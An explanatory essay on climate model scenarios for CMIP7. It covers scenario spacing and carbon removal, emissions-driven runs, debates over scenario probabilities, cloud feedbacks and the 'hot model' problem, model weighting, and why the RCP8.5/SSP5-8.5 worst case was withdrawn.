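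Several of the seven scenarios end the century at nearly the same temperature. High-to-Low and Medium finish only 0.1°C apart, as do Very Low and Low-to-Negative. The designers included them because they take different routes, which lets researchers study what happens to ice, oceans and ecosystems if the planet gets hotter first and then cools. For CMIP6, researchers had proposed spacing scenarios 0.25 to 0.3°C apart so that their model results could be told apart, and Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that the new spacing may be tighter. They suggest that centres with computer time for repeated runs give priority to the three lowest scenarios.

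The lower scenarios depend on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. By Hausfather's count, people in the Low-to-Negative scenario remove 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, equal to about 60 years of emissions at today's rate, and store around 1,750 billion tonnes of it underground. That is more than the 1,460 billion tonnes given in a recent estimate as a prudent limit for storage. It is debatable whether this is still plausible.

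### Why the models now receive emissions

In earlier rounds, ScenarioMIP used a simple model of the carbon cycle to convert each scenario's emissions into concentrations of carbon dioxide, and every climate model used those same concentrations. For CMIP7, ScenarioMIP asks every centre whose model includes a carbon cycle to use the emissions as input instead. The results then also vary in how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, partly because warming reduces the amount that oceans and plants absorb more in some models than in others.

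A simplified calculation shows why this tends to widen the spread. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the long-run warming T is roughly

T = S × log₂(C / 280)

where S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration in parts per million, and 280 is roughly the concentration before industrialisation. Take two models with sensitivities of 3 and 4°C. If both receive a concentration of 560, one doubling, they warm by 3 and 4°C. Now suppose that both receive the same emissions instead, and that the oceans and plants of the more sensitive model absorb less, so that its concentration reaches 640. It then warms by 4.8°C, and the gap between the models grows from 1 to 1.8°C. The two kinds of disagreement can also cancel out, for instance if the more sensitive model absorbs more carbon. Over a large group of models, though, a further source of disagreement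 is likely to widen the range.

The wider range better reflects what scientists don't know, but a reader can no longer tell from the warming alone whether two models differ in the carbon cycle or in the climate's response. ScenarioMIP therefore asks these centres to run the Medium scenario both ways, with the High and Low scenarios as lower-priority additions. In the review, Lamarque objected that the difference between the two methods could depend on the scenario. The designers agreed that it might, but said they couldn't ask for more computer time.

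Models without a carbon cycle will still use prescribed concentrations from the middle of the estimates, so their results will probably span a narrower range. Analysts who pool the two groups will have to allow for that. The change applies only to carbon dioxide, so every model will still use the same concentrations of methane, nitrous oxide and several other gases.

### The criticism about inequality

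Hickel and Slamersak (2022), Kanitkar and colleagues (2024) and Zimm and colleagues (2024) have criticised the scenarios behind IPCC reports as unjust. In many of these scenarios, poor countries still have much lower incomes and use much less energy than rich ones at the end of the century. The critics also argue that modellers pay too little attention to fairness in dividing the work of cutting emissions, removing carbon dioxide and adapting to warming.

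Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the concern is important but say these seven scenarios aren't the place to address it. The scenarios are meant to give climate models a range of global emissions, and the models don't respond in any consistent way to how people divide those emissions. The grid lets researchers pair the climate results with a description of a fairer society, and the designers urge them to do so. They also point to their larger steering committee, advisory group and rounds of review as ways of bringing in more points of view.

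This is a good answer for the climate runs. But governments also look at such scenarios to see which countries cut emissions and how fast, and those results depend on the modellers' choices. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention the discount rate, which sets how much weight a model gives to future costs and so affects how much of the work of cutting emissions it leaves to later generations. In the Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative scenarios, carbon prices start out higher in rich countries and converge by 2050 or 2070. The designers chose this because it seemed plausible given what countries are doing now, not because it was fair. The wider committee has also not much changed who builds the models. Institutions in the United States, Europe and Japan lead six of the seven marker teams, and a Brazilian university leads the other.

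### Should scenarios have probabilities?

SRES gave no probabilities and called all 40 scenarios equally valid. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in 2001. As the IPCC (2007) summarised his argument, decision-makers will inevitably put their own probabilities on scenarios if experts don't, and experts at least have established methods for controlling the biases in such judgements.

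Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. Both had worked on SRES, and Nakicenovic had led it. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. In the same month, however, climate scientists who wanted a probability range for future warming counted 35 of the SRES scenarios as equally likely. This supports Schneider's point that someone will supply the missing probabilities. Equal weights are also a judgement about probability, though an easy one to overlook.

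The weights given to the scenarios can change the answer considerably. Hausfather estimates that the chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150 is about 25 per cent in the Medium scenario and about 60 per cent in the High one. If these were the only two possible futures, giving the High scenario a probability of 10 per cent would make the overall chance 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 25, or about 29 per cent. Giving it a probability of 50 per cent would raise the overall chance to about 43 per cent, with no change in the climate science.

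Hausfather can give a chance of 4°C of warming within each scenario because scientists can test estimates of the climate's response against past temperatures. No comparable record exists for the politics and technology of the late 21st century. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) based their argument on this difference in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They regard probabilities as valuable for many properties of the climate but less convincing for social and economic change, because the drivers of emissions depend on one another and may change over time. The 21st century may also differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

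They describe this as "deep uncertainty", meaning that decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. They worried that if experts gave probabilities anyway, these might be inaccurate and lead governments to prepare for too narrow a range of futures. They also worried that the probabilities wouldn't settle disagreements, because decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their own values.

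Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with the decision instead of the forecast. An analyst tests a policy in thousands of possible futures, sorts the futures by whether the policy works or fails, and then looks for a cheap way to protect against the failures. The analyst uses probabilities only at the end and only where they matter, for example to find how likely severe damage would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. People who disagree about the probability of severe damage can still agree on that threshold.

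The method's proponents acknowledge that the analyst's choices of models, ranges and policies to test are still subjective. They think ordinary forecasting is probably more useful where a problem is scientifically well defined or there are few ways to hedge. A government deciding how much to spend on a risk may also find that no policy works in every future, and it then has to weigh the futures against each other after all.

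Researchers have continued to estimate probabilities. Some count how often a result appears across published scenarios. Others ask experts how likely different rates of population growth or technical progress are, and run the answers through an emissions model. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) based its assessment on experts' subjective judgements. Detlef van Vuuren, a co-author, went on to lead the design of the CMIP7 scenarios.

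Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the ScenarioMIP scenarios. They say that probabilistic projections of emissions can be valuable but rest on methods and subjective judgements that the research community doesn't widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They set no numerical threshold, and they call plausibility a subjective judgement that changes over time.

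Plausibility is itself a rough judgement of probability, so the designers haven't avoided probability entirely. The High and Very Low scenarios have to be as high and as low as plausible, and the designers expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. But they warn against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely one, and leave it to other researchers to work out how likely each scenario is.

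## Where do climate models disagree when they run the same experiment, and what does agreement prove?

When every model receives the same inputs, researchers can trace differences in the results to differences between the models. More than thirty years ago they traced most of the difference in simulated global warming to clouds, which are still the largest source of that difference. Agreement is harder to interpret. Models may give the same answer because it is right, but also because their builders shared code, adjusted the models to match the same observations or left out the same process.

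### Clouds in the early comparisons

In the late 1980s nobody could explain why climate models warmed by such different amounts when they received the same extra carbon dioxide. Running a model with an ocean until it has fully warmed takes a lot of computing, so Robert Cess of the State University of New York at Stony Brook and his colleagues used a test that needed less. Each modelling group fixed the sea temperatures, first 2°C colder than normal everywhere and then 2°C warmer, and kept its model in a permanent July. It then measured how much more heat the simulated planet lost to space in the warm run than in the cold one. AIMIP, the comparison of learned models, included a similar test with a warmer ocean.

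Dividing the extra heat loss by the roughly 4°C of warming between the runs gives λ, the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming. If a model loses 10 watts per square metre more in the warm run, λ is 2.5, and the roughly 4 watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm it by 4 / 2.5 = 1.6°C. If the extra loss is only a third as large, the model would warm by 4.8°C.

Cess, Potter and colleagues (1989), in *Interpretation of cloud-climate feedback as produced by 14 atmospheric general circulation models*, found a roughly threefold spread in climate sensitivity. *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes* (1990) extended the comparison to 19 models and found the same. When the groups calculated how much heat each model would have lost under clear skies, the models nearly agreed, so most of the spread came from how clouds changed as the sea warmed.

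A calculation in the IPCC's first assessment report (1990) shows why clouds were the difficult part. In *Processes and Modelling*, Cubasch and Cess calculated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide by adding one process at a time, starting from a forcing of 4 watts per square metre.

| What changes as the planet warms | λ, watts per square metre per °C | Warming from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
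| Temperature only | 3.3 | 1.2°C |
| Also, the air holds more water vapour, which traps heat | 2.3 | 1.7°C |
| Also, the extra vapour absorbs more sunlight | 2.1 | 1.9°C |

Changes like these, which amplify or reduce the original warming, are called feedbacks. The figure for trapped heat came from satellite measurements of how the greenhouse effect of water vapour varies with temperature, so evidence from outside the models supported it.

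No such evidence settled how clouds would respond to warming. In the present climate they reflect 44 watts per square metre of sunlight and trap 31 watts of heat, for a net cooling of 13. If a warmer climate reduced that cooling to 11, the extra 2 watts would increase the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide by half. But Cubasch and Cess saw no way to tell whether clouds would amplify the warming or reduce it. Fewer clouds would let in more sunlight but also let out more heat. Higher clouds would be colder and radiate less heat to space, which would add to the warming. Clouds with more water would be brighter but might also trap more heat.

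The chapter's list of published simulations includes several versions of one UK Meteorological Office model that differ mainly in how they treat clouds.

| Version of the Met Office model | Warming from a doubling |
|---|---|
| Cloud estimated from relative humidity | 5.2°C |
| Cloud water calculated explicitly | 2.7°C |
| The same, with a different treatment of ice | 3.2°C |
| Cloud water calculated explicitly, with the clouds' effect on radiation allowed to vary | 1.9°C |

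One group's versions of its model, which differ in their cloud code, gave both the highest and the lowest results in a list that also covers models from about nine other groups. Rewriting the clouds in one model was enough to reproduce the entire disagreement. But Cess and colleagues stressed that a model's cloud response results from all its processes together, not just its cloud code, since winds, moisture and rising air determine where clouds form.

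### How to read climate sensitivity from one run

Today researchers usually read a model's climate sensitivity from the experiment in which modellers suddenly quadruple carbon dioxide. They use the energy balance introduced earlier, with ΔT for the warming since the start of the run:

N = F − λΔT

If we plot each year's energy imbalance N against that year's ΔT, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which starts at the forcing F and slopes down by λ for every degree. Where the line reaches zero, we read off the final warming from two doublings, and half of that is the sensitivity:

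sensitivity = F / (2λ)

Two models might both have a forcing of 7.4 watts per square metre from the quadrupling. In one, λ is 1.2, so after 4°C of warming the imbalance has fallen to 7.4 − 4.8 = 2.6 watts. Its line reaches zero at 6.2°C, and its sensitivity is 7.4 / (2 × 1.2), or about 3.1°C. In the other, λ is 0.7, so the imbalance after 4°C is still 4.6 watts, and the sensitivity is 7.4 / (2 × 0.7), or about 5.3°C.

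Because sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ, the same error in λ changes sensitivity more in models that are already sensitive. Lowering λ by 0.2 raises the sensitivity of the model with a λ of 1.2 from 3.1 to 3.7°C, but raises the sensitivity of the model with a λ of 0.7 from 5.3 to 7.4°C. So if modellers are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate λ, their models' sensitivities will have a long tail at the high end.

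Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, used this method on 150 years of each model's run, after subtracting the control run to remove any drift. The straight line is an approximation, because λ falls during the run in many models, so the estimate tends to be lower than the warming the model would eventually reach. Zelinka and colleagues therefore call the estimate "effective" climate sensitivity. When they left out the first 20 years, the sensitivities rose by 6 per cent on average in CMIP6 and by 11 per cent in CMIP5.

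### Why the range widened in CMIP6

The CMIP6 models disagreed more than their predecessors. The table gives the results from Zelinka and colleagues.

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 28 | 27 |
| Modelling centres | 17 | 19 |
| Lowest sensitivity | 2.1°C | 1.8°C |
| Average sensitivity | 3.3°C | 3.9°C |
| Highest sensitivity | 4.7°C | 5.6°C |
| Average feedback from low clouds, watts per square metre per °C | 0.09 | 0.21 |

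Nine CMIP6 models were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. Flynn (2020) counted a slightly different set of models separately and found nearly the same ranges, 2.0 to 4.7°C for CMIP5 and 1.8 to 5.5°C for CMIP6. The high values remained as more groups submitted results. Zelinka's running tally, reported in E&E News' *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting*, had at least 14 of about 40 models above 4.5°C.

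The average sensitivity rose by about 0.55°C between the two generations of models. To find out why, Zelinka and colleagues shifted the forcings of one generation so that their average matched the other's, and then did the same with λ. The change in forcing explained about 20 per cent of the rise and the change in λ about 60 per cent. The change in λ came entirely from clouds, since the other feedbacks hardly differed. By the simple formula, an increase in cloud feedback from 0.09 to 0.21 lowers a λ of 1.2 to 1.08 and raises the sensitivity from 3.1 to 3.4°C.

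The very high sensitivities in CMIP6 also required a particular combination of λ and forcing. No CMIP6 model had a λ below the CMIP5 range or a forcing above it. In CMIP5 the models with the smallest λ also had the weakest forcing, so the two effects partly cancelled, but in CMIP6 the models with the smallest λ had average forcing. A λ of 0.7 with a forcing of 6.4 gives a sensitivity of 4.6°C, and with a forcing of 7.4 it gives 5.3°C. The preprint *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* reports a similar shift in runs with fixed sea temperatures, which measure forcing more directly. It also finds that the relationship depends on how researchers define the forcing, especially in CMIP6.

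Most of the cloud change was outside the tropics, in low clouds. Clouds over cold seas often contain water that stays liquid below 0°C, and some older models had too much ice in these clouds. When such a model warmed, the ice turned to droplets. Droplets reflect more sunlight than ice crystals do and are slower to fall out as rain or snow, so the clouds became brighter and lasted longer, which reduced the warming. CMIP6 models tend to start with more liquid water, so they have less ice to lose and this effect is much weaker.

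Zelinka and colleagues tested part of this with the control runs, in which nothing external changes. Over the ocean between 30 and 60 degrees south, they measured how low cloud varied from year to year with sea temperature and four other weather conditions. They then predicted the cloud changes in the quadrupling run by multiplying those relationships by how much each condition changed. Across the models, the predictions correlated significantly with the actual changes. Zelinka and colleagues also traced the cause to the response over warmer water, where low cloud and its water content increased in CMIP5 models but hardly changed in CMIP6 models. This explanation holds for the averages but may not apply to each model. They considered the role of liquid water plausible but wanted a more rigorous test.

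The rise in average sensitivity is less certain than it appears. After averaging the models from each centre, Zelinka and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Only the increase in the spread was statistically significant.

### What the IPCC did with the hot models

Making a model's clouds more realistic can make its sensitivity less realistic if the older version had two errors that cancelled out and only one was corrected. Zelinka and colleagues raised this possibility for the extra warming in CMIP6. Palm (2022) quotes a similar point in the NASA summary *Climate simulations*, that models should converge as they become more realistic, but in the meantime a single improvement can change a model's sensitivity.

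The IPCC therefore had newer, more detailed models for its 2021 report, some of which warmed by more than the other evidence supported. Earlier reports had mostly treated all models equally, a practice known as "model democracy". BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* reported that the 2021 assessment ended this practice. Lange's 2022 presentation on the consequences, *Too Hot To Be True*, listed the evidence behind the change: past climates, observed surface temperatures, the heat content of the ocean, and models of individual processes.

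For global temperature, the IPCC published what it called assessed warming. It adjusted the CMIP6 models' projections to fit the warming observed so far, and combined them with results from a much simpler energy-balance model set to match the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity. As a result, models that warmed too fast counted for less than those that matched the record.

This solved the problem only for global temperature. Studying heavy rain in Bangladesh or the hottest days in Spain requires daily data from a full climate model, and the archive still includes the hot models. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, a guest post by the scientists who raised the issue in *Nature*, explains that the assessed figures are little help for such local and daily questions.

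Many researchers kept averaging all the models in the archive. According to *Use of 'too hot' climate models exaggerates impacts of global warming* (2022), the plain average can put temperatures in 2100 up to 0.7°C above the IPCC's estimate. An impact study can also use implausible climate projections even if its own methods are sound. Lange noted that two of the five climate models behind one large set of impact simulations had high sensitivity, and that harms appeared earlier in these simulations than in the previous set. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* describes a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species, with about 5°C of warming by 2100 and 18°C by 2300.

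In *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather, Marvel, Zelinka and colleagues called on other researchers to follow the IPCC and use its assessed warming wherever global temperature is enough. For other questions, they preferred to organise results by the amount of warming instead of by date. If one model reaches 2°C of warming in 2038 and another in 2052, the researcher compares rainfall in those two years, which largely removes the effect of how fast each model warmed. Researchers who need results for particular dates can leave out the models that warm too fast or too slowly. The paper suggests keeping those that warm by 1.4 to 2.2°C by the time carbon dioxide doubles in the 1 per cent experiment, which is the IPCC's likely range.

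Organising results by warming works well for heatwaves, which respond quickly to temperature. It works less well for sea level and ice sheets, which also depend on how long the heat lasts. It doesn't show when changes will happen, which a city planning flood defences will want to know first. Excluding models gives dates, but leaves fewer models to show how much regional results might vary.

### What models have in common

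Agreement among models is convincing to the extent that their errors are independent. Modelling centres often share code because a new ocean or cloud scheme takes years to write and a good one is worth copying. Zelinka and colleagues named six CMIP6 models, from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, that researchers already knew to exceed the old range. The two British models are closely related, since UKESM1 is essentially HadGEM3-GC3.1 with the carbon cycle and chemistry added. The two American models, CESM2 and E3SMv1, grew out of the same earlier model. The six models therefore provide perhaps four separate results, and fewer if they share an ocean or other components.

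Standard statistics shows how much this can matter. If the errors of n models are equally large and correlate with each other by ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 27 models have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about three independent models, since 27 / (1 + 26 × 0.3) = 27 / 8.8. Adding more models hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or 3.3. The 0.3 is only an example. Zelinka and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how to define model independence accurately, and they settled for averaging the models from each centre. The same arithmetic applies to any group of experts or risk assessors who rely on the same data or copy each other's methods.

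Models can also agree because their builders tuned them to the same target. Most groups say they don't tune their models to past warming or to a chosen sensitivity, but some do. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg tuned its CMIP6 model to a sensitivity of about 3°C. The previous version had a sensitivity of 3.5°C and had warmed too much over the 20th century. Because the institute disclosed this, readers know that the model's match with past warming is partly the result of tuning. Outsiders can't tell whether this is true of a model if its builders don't say how they tuned it.

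Matching past warming doesn't settle a model's sensitivity anyway, because two errors can offset each other. Suppose that for each degree of warming, 0.8 watts per square metre go into heating the ocean. The imbalance N is then 0.8ΔT, and the energy balance becomes

ΔT = F / (λ + 0.8)

Two hypothetical models have the same positive forcing of 3.5 watts from greenhouse gases. In the first, λ is 1.2 and air pollution cools the planet by 0.8 watts, so it has warmed by 2.7 / 2.0, or about 1.35°C. In the second, λ is 0.7 and pollution cools by 1.5 watts, so it has warmed by 2.0 / 1.5, or about 1.33°C. Both fit the observed warming equally well, but their sensitivities are 3.1 and 5.3°C. If governments then eliminate the pollution, warming reaches 1.75°C in the first model and 2.3°C in the second.

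Cancelling errors are a concern with the CMIP6 models. Zelinka and colleagues noted that some high-sensitivity models reproduce the temperature record closely while others don't, and asked whether the successful ones do so through unreasonably strong cooling from aerosols. Ocean heat uptake may also explain the fit, which would be less troubling. Much of the extra cloud feedback in CMIP6 is over the Southern Ocean, where water carries heat into the depths efficiently. Warming there would show up late at the surface, so a sensitive model could fit the record without any cancelling error.

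All the models may also share a mistake, as Dunne and colleagues describe for the tropical Pacific. Over recent decades the western Pacific has warmed strongly and the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly, whereas the models on average produce the opposite pattern. In both the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, the observed trend is at the edge of the range of CMIP6 simulations or outside it. The models may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases or underestimate natural swings. Either error would matter beyond the Pacific, because the pattern of sea temperatures affects clouds, which affect how much the whole planet warms.

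Climate models agree that water vapour amplifies warming. The main reasons to trust this agreement are that the physics is simple and satellites have measured the effect. When the only evidence is that many models give the same answer, the agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on the choices that differ between those models, but it could still depend on the choices they share.

### Weighting models by skill and independence

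Instead of giving every model one vote, an analyst can give more weight to models that match observations and less to models that resemble each other. Brunner and colleagues (2020) did this for 33 CMIP6 models in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*. Their formula gives model i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

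Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the weights change with these distances. The numerator shrinks as a model's output moves away from the observations. The denominator grows with every other model that produces nearly the same output, so similar models split the weight between them.

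Suppose models A and B are near-copies that both project 5°C of warming, while model C differs from them and projects 3°C. The plain average is 4.3°C. If all three match the observations equally well, A and B each get a weight of about 1/2 and C gets 1, so the weighted average is 4.0°C. Now suppose A and B are each one σ_D from the observations and C is only half of σ_D away. The numerator of the weight is then 0.37 for each of A and B and 0.78 for C, and the weighted average falls to 3.6°C.

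Brunner and colleagues scored the models on surface temperature, including its trend, and surface air pressure. They used the models' output instead of their code to judge how independent the models were of one another, and this method did identify models known to share components as closely related. Some of the models that projected the most warming received low weights, mainly because they performed poorly. Under SSP5-8.5, weighting lowered the average warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7°C and narrowed the likely range by 13 per cent, to 3.1–4.6°C. Under SSP1-2.6, a scenario with rapid emissions cuts, it lowered the average by only 0.1°C, to 1.0°C, but narrowed the likely range by 24 per cent.

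To check whether the weights helped, they used simulations from the older CMIP5 models as stand-ins for the real world and tested whether weighting improved the projection of a future they already knew. This is a sensible test, but easier than projecting the real climate, because the CMIP5 models share ancestors with the models being tested.

The result also depends on the analyst's choices. Scoring models on rainfall could give different weights, and setting σ_D very small would put nearly all the weight on the few models that best match the record, perhaps by luck. No set of positive weights can produce an average outside the range of the models, so weighting cannot remove an error that all of them make in the same direction, as they may in the Pacific.

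### Narrowing the range with observations

Some researchers use observations to estimate sensitivity more directly, rather than to weight models. The simplest way is to put the measured warming, forcing and energy imbalance into the energy balance and solve for λ. With 1.2°C of warming, a forcing of 2.7 watts and an imbalance of 0.8 watts, λ is (2.7 − 0.8) / 1.2, or about 1.6. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts, the sensitivity is about 2.3°C. But if aerosols cool the planet more strongly and the true forcing is 2.0 watts, λ is 1.0 and the sensitivity is 3.7°C. The uncertainty about aerosols that lets different models fit the same record also limits how precisely we can estimate sensitivity from it.

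The method also tends to underestimate sensitivity. The preprint *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* tested it on the simulated past of eight CMIP6 models whose sensitivity was already known, using accurate values for their forcing. The estimates were generally 12 per cent below the sensitivity from the quadrupling run, mainly because λ changes over time. A correction of that size would raise an estimate of 2.3°C to 2.6°C. But the correction comes from models, including their doubtful patterns of ocean warming.

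Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020), in *Climate sensitivity of GFDL's CM4.0*, found that the energy budget method significantly underestimates the sensitivity of GFDL-CM4, the model AIMIP used for comparison. Yet the model also simulates too much warming over recent decades, and they conclude that it probably responds too strongly to rising carbon dioxide. Someone who relied on the energy budget alone could therefore miss that the model is probably too sensitive.

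Other researchers look for an emergent constraint, which is a relationship across models between something we can observe today and something we want to know about the future. For example, if models with more low cloud over warm water tend to have higher sensitivity, a satellite measurement of that cloud could show which sensitivities are realistic. But such a relationship can arise by chance, because a climate model produces thousands of quantities and a generation of CMIP has only a few dozen models, many of them related. An analyst who tests 1,000 quantities that have nothing to do with sensitivity should expect about 50 of them to pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance.

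A new generation of models can show which relationships were real. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund and colleagues (2020) applied 11 published constraints, most of them derived from CMIP5 or earlier models, to CMIP6. Nearly all became weaker, many of them substantially. On average, their ranges for sensitivity widened by 51 per cent and their best estimates rose by 12 per cent. Some of the original relationships may have been coincidences. Others probably failed because modellers had changed how the models represent clouds, so that a quantity that once went with high sensitivity no longer did. Researchers can test constraints derived from CMIP6 in the same way once sensitivity estimates are available for enough CMIP7 models.

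## Why was the highest emissions scenario withdrawn?

The CMIP7 designers dropped SSP5-8.5, the top scenario of the previous round, because they no longer consider its emissions plausible. It succeeded RCP8.5, which climate modellers had used for the 2013 IPCC report. The two scenarios marked the upper end of climate projections for about 15 years. Researchers had questioned the scenarios' assumptions about coal since at least 2017, and many people had come to treat the worst case as a forecast.

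### What RCP8.5 assumed

In *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, traces RCP8.5 to 2007, when the IPCC wanted the next projections to span the range of published emissions scenarios. Climate modellers needed one path with ambitious climate policy, one worst case and something in between. They cared little about why people would emit as much as in the worst case, because a climate model responds only to the emissions.

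RCP8.5 was the worst case. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, place its emissions at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available at the time, which assume no new climate policy. Some baselines had emissions as low as RCP4.5's.

In RCP8.5, coal use grows about fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions triple. When oil runs short later in the century, people turn coal into vehicle fuel. These assumptions seemed more plausible in 2011, when the scenario's developers published it. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that global emissions had just risen by 30 per cent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, while the alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Tripling emissions over 90 years requires growth of only about 1.2 per cent a year, less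 than half the pace of that decade.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Modellers measure the effect of climate policy against a baseline, which is a scenario without that policy. In the common set of four, RCP2.6 assumed drastic emissions cuts and the two middle paths assumed that forcing would stabilise, so researchers who needed a baseline had only RCP8.5. It was unusually high for a baseline, but it became the only one available when the many published scenarios were reduced to four.

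Using the worst case as the baseline exaggerates how much warming a policy avoids. Suppose a policy would hold warming in 2100 to 2.5°C. Compared with a worst case of 4.5°C, it appears to avoid 2°C of warming, but compared with a typical baseline of 3.5°C, it avoids only 1°C.

Some papers went further and called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the likely outcome without climate action. Hausfather and his co-authors partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The description persisted after researchers criticised it. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote that people had long described RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no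 climate policies, and that this description "remains 100% accurate".

According to Schmidt, consultants and banks have used the CMIP6 projections as if they were predictions, and people planning adaptation have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely outcome. He was less concerned in 2020, when he wrote in *BAU wow wow* that he was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as an IPCC report had suggested, but considered the change "not very substantive". That is reasonable for a climate modeller, since the label doesn't affect the simulation, but the label can determine which simulation a bank uses to estimate its losses or a city uses to decide how high to build a sea wall.

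### The criticism

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the world might not have enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5. They called a fivefold increase in coal use "exceptionally unlikely". Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, quotes their conclusion that the scenario no longer offered "physically relevant information" to justify continued emphasis on it in research or policy.

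The strength of this argument depends on what counts as recoverable. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. Resources also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract now, so higher prices or better technology can turn resources into reserves. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that even their new, lower High scenario burns considerably more fossil fuel than total reserves, though considerably less than total resources. A comparison with reserves alone would therefore rule out the new scenario too. The stronger argument is that people are unlikely to pay for so much extra coal when solar and wind power keep getting cheaper.

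In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made a narrower case in *Nature*, asking researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that the worst case was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but they have grown much more slowly since then and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

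### The defence

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in 2020 that the world's total emissions to date still matched RCP8.5, and that the scenario therefore remained useful for the period to mid-century. The total was a reasonable measure to use, because warming depends mainly on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Hausfather and Peters responded with a letter, *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (2020).

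A match in total emissions is weak evidence about the future, because the total changes more slowly than yearly emissions. Suppose two paths start at 40 billion tonnes a year, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other stays flat. After ten years, the growing path's yearly emissions are 22 per cent higher, but its total over the decade is only 12 per cent higher. The percentage difference in totals would be smaller still if the paths had also shared several earlier decades.

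A better defence is that high-emissions runs have scientific uses even if nobody expects such emissions. One of these uses is separating the effect of warming from natural variability. A researcher who averages n runs of the same model reduces the random error to σ/√n, where σ is the typical random variation of a single run. To detect a change of size d that is twice this error, the researcher needs

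n = (2σ/d)²

If the standard deviation of a region's rainfall is 10 per cent of the average and the change is also 10 per cent, four runs are enough to detect the change. If a scenario with half the warming produces half the change, researchers need sixteen runs. A high-emissions scenario therefore saves a lot of computer time.

High scenarios also provide data on a very warm planet. The IPCC averaged its models' results at 2, 3 and 4°C of warming, regardless of the year in which each model reached that level. Schmidt explains that, in practice, only SSP5-8.5 took enough models to 3 and 4°C. This use of the scenario doesn't depend on how or when people emit the carbon.

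Schmidt's other example is less convincing. Ice-sheet modellers used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 as high and low bounds, and none of their models simulated Greenland melting as fast as observed, even under RCP8.5. He suggests that if ice-sheet models respond too weakly, a forcing that is too strong might give a more likely result. But that result would be right only because two errors cancelled, and nobody could say whether they would still cancel in 2100. It would be clearer to use a realistic forcing and report that the ice models respond too weakly.

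### Why SSP5-8.5 lasted until 2026

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism of RCP8.5 in 2017, when work on the CMIP6 scenarios was already well under way. That work ran from the first data in 2015 to the final climate runs in 2020. Schmidt says the complaints about plausibility came many years after the models had run, which is true of much of the public argument but not of Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper.

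The CMIP6 designers also wanted results that researchers could compare with CMIP5, which was one reason to keep a scenario that reached a forcing of 8.5 W/m². The IPCC's 2021 report then used SSP5-8.5 for its highest projection, 4.4°C of warming by 2081–2100. Impact studies come after the scenarios and climate model runs, so some still relied on assumptions about coal made in 2015 well into the 2020s. For CMIP7, the designers dropped the aim of matching earlier scenarios. They think the compulsory experiments, which have not changed, are better for comparing generations of models.

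Van Vuuren and colleagues published their decision in April 2026, writing that the high emission levels of CMIP6 "have become implausible" because the cost of renewables has fallen, climate policy has emerged, and because of recent emission trends. They also noted that many of the low CMIP6 scenarios no longer fit, because emissions in the 2020s have not fallen as those scenarios assumed.

In the new set's High scenario, governments abandon climate policy, perhaps because voters oppose wind farms or worry about fossil fuel jobs, and material shortages stop renewables from getting cheaper. The designers say it is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario" and is not the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

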